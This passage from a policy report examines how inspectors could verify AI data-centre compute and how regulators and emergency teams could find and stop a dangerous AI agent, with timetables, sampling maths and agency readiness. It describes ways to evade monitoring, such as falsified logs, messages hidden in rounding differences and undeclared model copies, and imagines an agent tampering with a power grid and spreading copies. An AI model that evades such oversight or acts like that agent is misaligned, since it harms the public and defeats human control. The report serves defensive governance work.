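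An operator can falsify telemetry if its own machines produce it, so inspectors need separate meters. Even with accurate meters, the operator could claim that a declared job ran inefficiently and use the spare capacity for something else. To expose this, the inspector has to know how efficiently the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating that as an open research problem.

It is also unclear how accurately a chip's work can be estimated from its power use. Lucid Computing, a startup that builds verification tools, aims to do this for Nvidia's H100 chips with an error of at most 10% (*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*), but has not yet reported a result. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10% error could hide the work of 10,000. Power measurements are therefore useful for catching crude cheating, but inspectors would need a more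 precise method to detect subtler cheating.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Recomputation tests the operator's log directly. For each job, the operator records the input, model version, settings and output, and commits to these records by giving the inspector hashes of them. The inspector then chooses some entries at random, and the operator supplies the original records for those entries to trusted machines in a sealed facility. The machines run the same model on the same input and compare the result with the recorded output.

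Cankaya's design uses at least three independent sets of machines: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. All three must agree before any result leaves the facility. The chips that do the heavy calculations don't receive the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it.

The number of randomly chosen log entries an inspector needs to check doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the entries is false, the chance of finding at least one false entry among n random entries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1% of entries are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the log has a million entries or a billion. But random sampling is poor at finding a single false entry. If only one entry in a log of a million is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of including it.

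Checking a match is harder than it sounds, because two honest machines can get slightly different answers. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding 4 again still gives 1,000
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

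An AI model adds up billions of numbers, and different chips and software versions add them in different orders. The order can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip handles together. Changing the order can slightly change the results, and these differences can accumulate until the model picks a different word. After that, two answers to the same prompt may have little in common.

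One solution is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers who pay an AI company to train or run models. The stored data has to match its hash exactly, but the recalculated numbers only have to be close, within a threshold that depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. This is practical, but an operator could hide messages in the permitted differences or disguise extra work as rounding errors.

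Another solution is to reproduce the rounding errors too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary, unmodified software. He got exactly the same numbers every time if he kept these conditions the same:

- the type of chip
- the software versions
- the number format of the model's weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
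- the batch size.

Two chips of the same type gave identical results, even at different cloud companies. Results differed only for some models with compressed weights, whose software let parts of the chip add numbers in whatever order they finished. Switching to different software for the same model removed the differences.

Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is running, so the operator only has to log one extra number, the batch size, at each step. Cankaya's method doesn't change the operator's software. Earlier researchers changed the software to make results independent of batch size, but this slowed the model by about 20%.

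He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. Inspectors could use it to check work from a chip they don't own. This is the strongest published evidence that exact recomputation is possible, but he ran the complete calculation only for a small model with about 4 billion weights. The program isn't optimised for speed, and the experiments cover running models but not training them.

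A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since a software fault, a wrong setting in the log or a memory error may also cause one. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame malfunctions, while an inspector who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to measure the normal error rate and agree on an investigation procedure before the first mismatch.

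A match shows only that a particular model produced a particular answer. Somebody still has to judge whether the model was allowed to produce it. Cankaya suggests using AI models for this, since inspectors couldn't read millions of records, but these models could misjudge an unusual job or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

Cryptography may eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. In one system that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip. The same chip would normally do the calculation in less than a second, so at present an operator could practically prove only a small sample of its calculations.

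### Proving that memory is empty

A data centre may hold a forbidden model that isn't running. An inspector can rule this out by having the operator fill all the memory with something else. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, describes the procedure. The inspector sends a random starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows only a very short time for each answer.

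A machine that had kept an old model in part of its memory would be missing some of the new data. It might recalculate the missing pieces when the inspector asked for them, so Amodo made the calculation too slow for this to work. The processor in its test could do about 40,900 steps within the one-millisecond limit, but recreating a missing piece would take at least 65,536. The inspector never sees what was in the memory before.

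Amodo erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, along with an attached disk. It then measured the calculation on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and estimated that a unit of the larger GB200 system would need about 43 minutes. Amodo corrected an earlier estimate that had left out part of the security requirement, and it hasn't yet measured how long the questions and answers would take.

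Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 when the firm filled it, which took 95 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help.

The operator also has to erase all connected machines at the same time, since it could otherwise move the hidden data between them. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't worked out how to erase it. The erasing software itself needs some space, which Amodo expects to keep below one gigabyte. That is far too small for a leading model but more than enough for stolen passwords or a program that restores the model later.

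### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

All the technical tools depend on people. Someone has to check that the operator hasn't laid an extra cable around the network tap or replaced a power meter. Cankaya's design requires constant monitoring of who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch, and random inspections of the taps and other security parts. Inspectors can also count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry without looking at any models, although the operator may worry about what else they notice.

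Interviews with staff can reveal contradictions between the official records and the work people remember doing. Interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that their value depends on how well the staff can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them for other purposes.

Whistleblowers can report things that inspectors would not think to ask about. Suppose 100 employees know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance could be close to zero in a country that punishes informers harshly, and an operator can reduce it by telling fewer people.

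The US Senate has passed a bill to encourage reports of chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information and forbid employers to retaliate. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval when the Senate passed it. It covers only smuggling, so an engineer who reported a forbidden training run would get no reward.

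People are also the best hope of finding an undeclared data centre, because a tap or power meter works only where somebody has installed it. Governments can look for large buildings and power lines in satellite images, examine suppliers' records and use spies. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal the general pattern of a country's investments but not the details of its computations. If developers can spread training over many small data centres, as the Oxford study assumes, even the general pattern will be harder to see.

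### Testing the tools together

Engineers are beginning to combine these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, but gives no measurements of accuracy or cost. The pilot's recomputation method accepts small numerical differences, whereas Cankaya's requires an exact match.

Lucid Computing is setting up a test at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It plans to fit two servers, with a total of 16 H100 chips, with tools that check where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model they have loaded. Real work will continue during the test. Lucid has a target for power measurements, and it also wants the system to detect any unauthorised move of a chip and any traffic above an agreed limit.

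The host institute will then attack the system, for example by faking attestations and power data or by tampering with the hardware. It will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. That makes the test much more informative than a vendor's demonstration, although Lucid still chose the claims and the equipment.

The work is scheduled to last 18 months and should fill an important gap. According to Lucid, Amodo's own review of the field found that nobody had begun organised attacks on recomputation systems. It also rated the security of the trusted machines and the installation of taps "not on track". Lucid acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend such a system from two servers to a data centre with 100,000 chips, where inspectors would have to install far more devices and check that each was connected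 properly.

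## Using one verification system for regulation and emergencies

Fitting a large data centre with taps, meters and trusted machines would be expensive, so it matters whether regulators and emergency teams could use the same equipment. A regulator checks whether an operator is following the rules, while an emergency team tries to find a dangerous AI system and stop it. Both need to know which chips are running, what they are doing and who ordered the work.

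### The case for sharing

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, checking what customers do, and enforcing rules. Record keeping helps both regulators and incident investigators. Providers already record who rents their machines and how much each customer uses, because they need this for billing. A regulator could search these records for a developer that trained a large model without reporting it. After an incident, investigators could use the same records to link a machine to a customer and trace the fault.

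They also suggest continuous monitoring for riskier work and spot checks for less risky work, including checks after a suspicious event. They proposed this for compliance, but an emergency team could use the same arrangement.

By 2024 estimates, providers could easily keep records and cut off a customer's account. But an emergency team often wants to stop one particular model wherever it is running, and a provider could not do that without seeing customers' code or data.

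Other researchers also expect the tools to have several uses. Barnett and colleagues state that tools for locating chips and monitoring their use would help in an emergency shutdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many treaty tools would also work for domestic regulation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and argues that it would serve wider national-security purposes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that after a serious incident, governments might extend existing security equipment to many more data centres.

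These works support using the same components for regulation and emergencies. The idea of a single system with a light setting for regulation and a heavy one for emergencies is an inference from them, as are the sampling rates, switching rules and emergency timetable that follow.

People inside the industry want such tools too. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

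Amodo presents verification as the answer to this request. This is reasonable, because a company is unlikely to slow down unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. But the signatories wanted a way to slow a whole industry, and a tool designed for that may be no use when one system has to be stopped at short notice. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on both emergency preparedness and verification, says that no US agency can currently verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them.

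### What each user needs

| | Regulator | Emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An answer within weeks is often enough | A first answer within minutes, a fuller one within hours |
| Coverage | A sample of the work at every large data centre | Every machine that might be running one particular system |
| Precision | Evidence that survives a dispute | The right server and account; proof can wait |
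| Secrecy | A verdict without private data | Sometimes the prompts, outputs and customer's name |
| False alarms | Few, because an accusation does lasting damage | Many, if the first measure is cheap and reversible |

Coverage is the hardest requirement to reconcile between the two uses, because an emergency team has to find every copy of the system, while a regulator only has to catch a cheater once.

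Compute accounting illustrates the problem. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation. Suppose a centre with 100,000 chips can account for 98% of a month's work. The other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month. That might reassure a regulator looking for a very large training run. But 2,000 chips could also run 250 copies of a model that needs eight chips, so an emergency team would learn very little from the accounting.

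### How much sampling an emergency needs

Suppose trusted machines rerun randomly chosen one-minute segments of each server's log. If the inspector picks each segment with probability p, and k segments don't match what the server did, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses the same formula to check a model's training steps.

- 1% rerun: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%, so detection takes about 300 deviating segments, or 5 hours on one server
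- 10% rerun: 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%, so 29 segments are enough, or 29 minutes on one server

Deviating segments add up faster when more servers are involved. A forbidden training run on 1,000 servers would produce 1,000 of them in its first minute, so even light sampling would almost certainly include one. Light sampling therefore suits a regulator looking for big violations. But an emergency team may need to find a single copy on a single server, which light sampling could take longer to catch.

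Very short actions are likely to go undetected either way. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a 10% sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of including a single bad one. An agent that needs one minute to send out a stolen password would probably not be caught.

The times are also correct only if a rerun always exposes a false segment. *ReplayAudit* warns that a valid hash doesn't prove that the operator did the recorded work, so verification depends on the rerun. If reruns exposed only 80% of false segments, the 29 minutes would become 36. The trusted machines also need time to finish the reruns, which would delay the answer further.

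Finding every copy takes longer than finding one. If 20 hidden copies each run on their own server, and each has a 95% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all of them is only 36% (0.95²⁰). The copies would have to run for about 57 minutes at the heavy setting, or almost 10 hours at the light one, for the chance of catching all 20 to reach 95%.

The inspector can apply the heavy setting to past records, because the operator has already committed to them. Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to load new screening programs without installing new hardware. After an alarm at noon, a team could rerun 10% of the morning's segments and search them for one suspicious model, if the operator still had the original data. This is the best technical argument for sharing one system, because an emergency team that brings its own equipment can't record what happened before it arrived.

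The team can also choose what to check within each segment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that checking one block of the calculation at each training step is enough to detect a swapped model. An attacker doesn't know in advance which threat the checks will target.

### What the heavy setting costs

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and rerunning a piece of work takes as much computing power as the original. Suppose also that the operator, the inspector and a third party each use their own trusted machines.

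| Setting | Trusted chips per set | Total for three sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all work | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% of work on a suspicious tenth of the chips, 1% of the rest | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| 10% of all work | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The chips alone for heavy sampling everywhere would cost three times Cankaya's 10% limit, while targeted sampling could stay within it. An emergency team should therefore use cheap records to narrow the search before rerunning work.

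Heavier sampling also produces more false alarms. If the centre's chips sit in 12,500 servers, they generate 750,000 one-minute segments an hour. If one rerun in 10,000 fails to match because of an innocent fault, the light setting would produce a false mismatch about every 80 minutes and the heavy setting one about every 8 minutes. A regulator has to explain each mismatch before accusing anyone, but an emergency team can use unexplained mismatches as hints about where to look next.

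The light setting also saves money but detects problems later. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) describes this tradeoff for stored data, not AI. If an inspector waits, more of the data may become corrupted, which makes the next check more likely to find a problem but leaves the corruption unnoticed for longer. That delay may be acceptable to a regulator, but an emergency team is trying to prevent the damage that would occur during it.

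### Who may switch it on

Turning on the heavy setting produces more verdicts but doesn't stop anyone's work, so the operator, the inspector and a neutral third party could each have the right to turn it on alone. To prevent one party from keeping it on permanently, it should switch off after perhaps 72 hours unless two of them agree to extend it.

A stop order can do far more damage. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Suppose each of three parties has a 90% chance of answering a call within an hour and a 5% chance of having its vote controlled by a hacker or dishonest official.

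| Who must approve | Chance of an answer within an hour | Chance of a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| One named party | 90% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

On these invented figures, requiring two of the three parties is faster and safer than relying on one. Requiring all three protects best against abuse, but it would often leave the team waiting. The calculation treats the parties as independent, so it would be too optimistic if all three used the same vulnerable software or if a disaster cut off their communications.

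### An emergency hour by hour

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday, an electricity company finds an AI agent changing settings in its control system. The agent's connection comes from a compute provider with 100,000 chips in four monitored data centres.

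By 03:00, the team should know which chips are involved. The provider checks the time of the connection against its network and customer records and finds eight servers rented by one customer. The chip registry shows which building they are in. The provider immediately cuts the servers' outbound traffic, since this takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The records are less useful if the agent is working through someone else's hacked computer, because the address then leads only to another victim.

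By about 05:00, the team should know what the servers are running. In Cankaya's design, the operator can supply a manifest, a list of what each stretch of recorded traffic contains. If the manifest names a model, trusted machines can check that by rerunning all the work since 01:00 rather than just a sample. Four hours on eight servers is 32 server-hours, which 125 trusted servers could finish in about 15 minutes if the work divides evenly. Preparing the records would probably take much longer than the rerun.

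Recomputation fails if the customer has encrypted its data and refuses to hand over the keys. It also can't show who wanted the commands, only which model wrote them. Cankaya's trusted machines release a result only if they agree, so one faulty machine could delay the answer. The provider should keep the traffic blocked while it waits.

The stop order follows at 05:00, once the electricity company has put its equipment into a safe state. The provider suspends the customer's account, which Heim and colleagues consider highly feasible. However, this does not necessarily stop the model, because the customer may have a second account under another name or with another provider.

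Next, the team has to confirm that the servers have stopped. Under Lieu's bill, officials could check the company's confirmation through audits, operational data, on-site inspections or forensic reviews, according to Anadolu. The team could get a first answer within minutes from shared equipment. A network tap shows whether data is still leaving the servers, and a power meter on their rack shows whether the chips are working. A meter for the whole building wouldn't help, because 64 chips use only a tiny fraction of its power.

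Neither instrument can detect an idle model in memory or on a disk. The operator can prove that it has erased the memory and disks, but this would take about a day at the disk speeds in Amodo's test. Investigators would also have to copy everything before the erasure.

From about 08:00, the team looks for copies elsewhere in the four data centres, starting with the logs of which models each machine has loaded. A copy that somebody forgot but logged honestly should turn up quickly. A search like this might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. If an agent or a dishonest customer has falsified the logs, the team needs to sample heavily. Finding 20 running copies that way takes around an hour, plus the time for the reruns.

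Sampling won't find a copy that isn't running, or one outside the monitored centres. By Saturday evening, the team could therefore report that it had found no running copy in these four centres, but not that the system was gone. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that centre closely.

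Suppose the customer wants to restart on Monday. Attestation can show that its servers have loaded the approved version, and the inspector can keep the sampling rate at 10% for the first few days. These tools confirm that the intended model is running but not that it is safe, so the customer still has to repair the fault and test the agent before restarting.

This timetable is optimistic, since it assumes that the equipment is already installed, the staff are available and the provider cooperates.

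### Checking a longer pause

After a serious incident, a government might want all leading developers to stop improving their models for several months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require this now with almost no preparation. In the simplest version, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training.

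The group wants auditors with extensive access inside the companies to check this, although it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. That seems plausible for American companies, but a rival country would probably want technical checks as well, because it couldn't rely on American auditors or penalties.

The rule has loopholes. A company could have an outside customer use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. It could also save records of customers' requests and train on them after the pause. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. A network tap and recomputation could show that the chips were answering requests, but not what the customer planned to do with the answers.

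More selective rules are harder to check. For example, the group suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide whether each task counted as AI research. A complete halt to training is blunter but easier to verify quickly.

### Objections to sharing

A remote stop function would attract hackers, and officials could misuse it. Adam Thierer told Reason that the kill-switch bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve problems. Baker and colleagues have similar concerns about chips that would slow down unless an inspector regularly approved their work. The security features these chips need also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024.

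The best approach is to build monitoring equipment that can't shut anything down. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting monitoring devices from the internet, partly so that an inspector can't sabotage many of them at once with a single message. Disconnected devices can't serve as a central off switch. The shared equipment would find the AI system and confirm that it had stopped, while the operator's staff would carry out the shutdown order. Heim and colleagues also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. But a hostile operator could refuse the order, and the government would then have to cut the site's power or network connections.

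The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing power is hard to use against one disliked company because it applies to all frontier developers equally. Rules that depend on an assessment of each company's risk are easier to abuse. An emergency order has to single out a particular system, so it needs stronger protection against abuse than a general pause does.

Companies also fear for their trade secrets. Heim and colleagues think providers can work out the type and amount of computing from information they mostly already have, without reading customers' data. This would satisfy many regulators, but an emergency team may need to read the agent's instructions. A sensible design would give regulators and emergency teams the verdicts, and release the original records only under a warrant or emergency order that names particular servers.

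Heavy sampling makes the secrecy problem worse, because ten times as much private material enters the trusted machines. Cankaya warns that a sabotaged machine could leak one bit of information through each deliberate fault. He wants the parties to agree on how many faults to allow before investigating. An emergency setting would need its own limit, since more checks also produce more accidental faults.

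Small and hidden computers are a more serious gap. Scher and Thiergart would exempt machines that can't support a large training run, which saves a regulator a lot of work, but some of those machines could run a dangerous model that already exists. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder doesn't address undeclared computers, and Barnett and colleagues give the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest readiness rating. Responders would have to rely on intelligence agencies and victims' logs to find copies of a model on such machines. A shared system would still be useful in cases like the July break-in, where the models ran on the developer's own machines.

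Equipment for slow treaty checks may be too slow for emergencies. Baker and colleagues had months-long work in mind. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research.

The objection holds for the first hour, when responders will depend mainly on the developer's monitors and the provider's ordinary records. But tools that take hours can still be useful for confirming a stop and searching for copies. Some of the simpler measures are also available now. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections and the tracking of chip shipments as technically ready, and want international tracking to begin soon because it will become harder with time.

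Finally, emergency use could damage trust in the ordinary checks. If officials used the emergency setting to look for minor violations, operators would have a reason to oppose the equipment or keep poorer records. Under a treaty, one country could fake an emergency to get a closer look at a rival's data centres.

The parties could limit how often each may activate the heavy setting alone, and require the approval of two out of three after that. They could also agree that inspectors may not use what they find in an emergency to punish minor, unrelated violations. Some offenders would escape a fine, but that is worthwhile if it persuades operators to accept the equipment. The protection shouldn't cover serious violations, because an operator could otherwise report a false emergency to gain immunity for a forbidden training run.

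## People, agencies and exercises a fast response needs

The Saturday timetable in the last section depends on people as well as equipment. At 02:00, someone at the compute provider has to answer the phone, have permission to cut off a paying customer, and know whom to call at the AI developer.

Two years before the July break-in, Wasil, Smith and colleagues urged the US government to prepare for calls like this in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). In one scenario, employees at an AI company are worried about a dangerous new system but don't know whom to tell. They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, and auditors inside AI companies, like the permanent inspectors at nuclear plants.

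### Seven things to have ready

| Capacity | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| A duty officer who is reachable at any hour and may order a first restriction | An alert waits until Monday, or staff see the problem but can't act on it |
| Technical staff with security clearances and signed access agreements | Intelligence agencies can't share what they know, and lawyers negotiate access while logs expire |
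| Secure channels outside the affected network | An agent with stolen credentials may read the responders' plans or send false instructions |
| Reserved computing power | Investigators get through the evidence too slowly |
| A portable toolkit | The team has to copy evidence with machines the agent may control |
| Named contacts at developers and compute providers | Responders know where an attack comes from but can't reach anyone able to stop it |
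| Agreed roles | Each organisation waits for another to act, or one rebuilds a machine before another has copied it |

Every contact needs a deputy. If responders have to reach five people, and each answers within an hour 90% of the time, the chance that all five answer in that time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each has an equally reliable deputy, and the two are rarely unavailable for the same reason, the chance of reaching at least one person in every pair is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

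A reporting form can't replace these contacts. CISA updated its online form in November, and a report now takes about 30 minutes to prepare and complete, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). The form now uses standard terms for attackers' techniques, so analysts can more easily see when two organisations are describing the same campaign. That might have helped in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same incident without knowing it. But the form's main categories are malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, and an agent that exceeds its instructions doesn't clearly fit any of them.

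The need for reserved computing power is easy to underestimate. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each and investigators searched them separately for twelve kinds of behaviour, the AI analysts would process 78 billion tokens. This would take about 32 hours at METR's original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, or just over three hours at the higher limit OpenAI later granted.

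The portable toolkit should hold the usual contents of a fly-away kit, plus hashes of known models for recognising copies, a model that can analyse malicious code offline, and working credentials for the reserved machines.

### Who does what in the first hour

Andrea Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Her *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) lists nine topics that an organisation's response policy should cover. They include who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable for the response, how to document everyone who has handled the evidence, and when to keep watching a system or intervene. OpenAI's on-call staff faced that last question on 27 June.

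She also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. Finding out why a complicated AI system failed can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. This is one of the easiest measures for a company that uses AI but doesn't build it, because the company can write the plan without seeing inside the model.

In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% involved no attacker. The incidents date from before modern agents, and the press probably missed many attacks. The result is still a reason to include someone who understands the AI system on the response team, since security staff mostly train to deal with intruders.

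Some decisions can't wait even for a good duty officer. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A duty officer who took ten minutes to answer would often be too late to prevent that. Software or the staff on the spot therefore have to impose the first restriction, which the duty officer can then extend or lift. In its alert of 30 November, CISA asks organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to practise their plans regularly.

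### What the United States has in December 2026

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, tests frontier models and receives developers' voluntary reports of control incidents. It has experience testing models securely but has not publicly shown that it can take a report at night and organise a response.

CAISSI receives only $10m a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director of the centre. CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of this arrangement hope it will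 bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

Keeping a duty officer, a model specialist and a forensic specialist on shift around the clock would cost roughly $3.75m, or more than a third of CAISSI's budget. A week has 168 hours, and if each employee can cover 34 of them after leave and training, each post needs about five people. The three posts would need 15 people, at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads. Staffing one desk and keeping specialists on call at home would cost much less, but CAISSI would still have to take the money from its testing.

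CISA has more relevant experience. MeriTalk reports that CISA has responded to many attacks in which criminals or spies used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA did not say how many or publish its response times. It found that AI agents make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change the basic techniques, so ordinary security methods still apply. A control incident at a developer would test different skills, such as finding every running copy of a model.

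CISA's role in federal AI policy is uncertain. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA is the national coordinator for the security of that infrastructure, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the announcement did not include CISA. The force might still call on CISA in an emergency, but it would be better to agree on the agency's role beforehand.

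Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes two Republican bills, introduced on 18 November, that would strengthen CISA with a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists from companies and universities and a board to investigate the causes of major cyber and AI incidents. The board could open an investigation only by majority vote and would have no enforcement powers. The board would be useful for learning from incidents, but the recruitment programme could help more in the first hours of one.

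The NSA is the third federal recipient of voluntary reports. Its main advantage is access to secret intelligence, which might reveal that a foreign government has stolen a model or is directing an agent. Outsiders can't judge how quickly it would share such information with a developer, and engineers without security clearances couldn't receive all of it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

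The Super Intelligence Force has political authority but has only just begun to build a response system. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI will end on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for a system through which AI companies will warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

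The force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But according to a White House account of the first meeting, they did not discuss any new laws or rules. The warning has no deadline, so companies can decide what counts as a delay. The force has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. The report may help with planning, but it won't give victims anyone to call.

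The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It will pursue foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The unit could help if a control incident turned out to be a crime. But in the first hour of an incident, a company might now be unsure which of at least five federal bodies to call. A single duty desk that alerted the others would solve this.

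Six companies have promised to improve their own controls. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and the commitments are voluntary, although Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that such promises can gradually influence what people regard as reasonable conduct. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced some dates, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

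- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls
- by 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls will be in place, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to have met to review compliance.

The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These dates are more useful than a general promise, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of the milestones sets a response time or requires a drill. The Associated Press also reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the accord.

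A House subcommittee scheduled a hearing for 10 December on readiness for a possible major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists witnesses from two companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, but none from the agencies that would have to respond.

### Britain, the European Union and China

According to the Associated Press, CAISSI has about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, so the British institute has roughly $80m a year. The institute mainly does research and tests models. In a national emergency, it would probably advise the National Cyber Security Centre, which already has a central role in responding to cyber crises. The larger budget gives Britain more specialists to call on, but it doesn't show how quickly they would be available.

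The EU AI Office receives the serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under the EU's code of practice, developers also estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tier they have defined, so that the authorities can plan for it. These estimates could be more valuable than the incident reports, because the shortest reporting deadline is two days, which is too long for an office that is supposed to coordinate the response in the first hours.

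China has the most complete written plan of the three. The four phases in its generative AI guidelines come from its emergency law, and the government has used the same system for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. A national plan released in February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The guidelines also define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and recommend monitoring models' inputs and outputs automatically in real time.

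Experience with floods and epidemics helps a government mobilise people, but it doesn't show that officials can trace an AI agent or stop a model. Zhang and colleagues think that much technical work remains and that preparation for catastrophic AI risks is underdeveloped. The clear division of phases is worth copying, but a drill would be better evidence of China's readiness than the documents.

### Tabletop exercises

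In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a fictional emergency without touching real systems. An organiser gradually reveals new facts, and the participants decide whom to call, what to share and what to do. These exercises are a good way to find problems such as a missing phone number or two agencies that both think they are in charge, but they can't test whether an off switch works.

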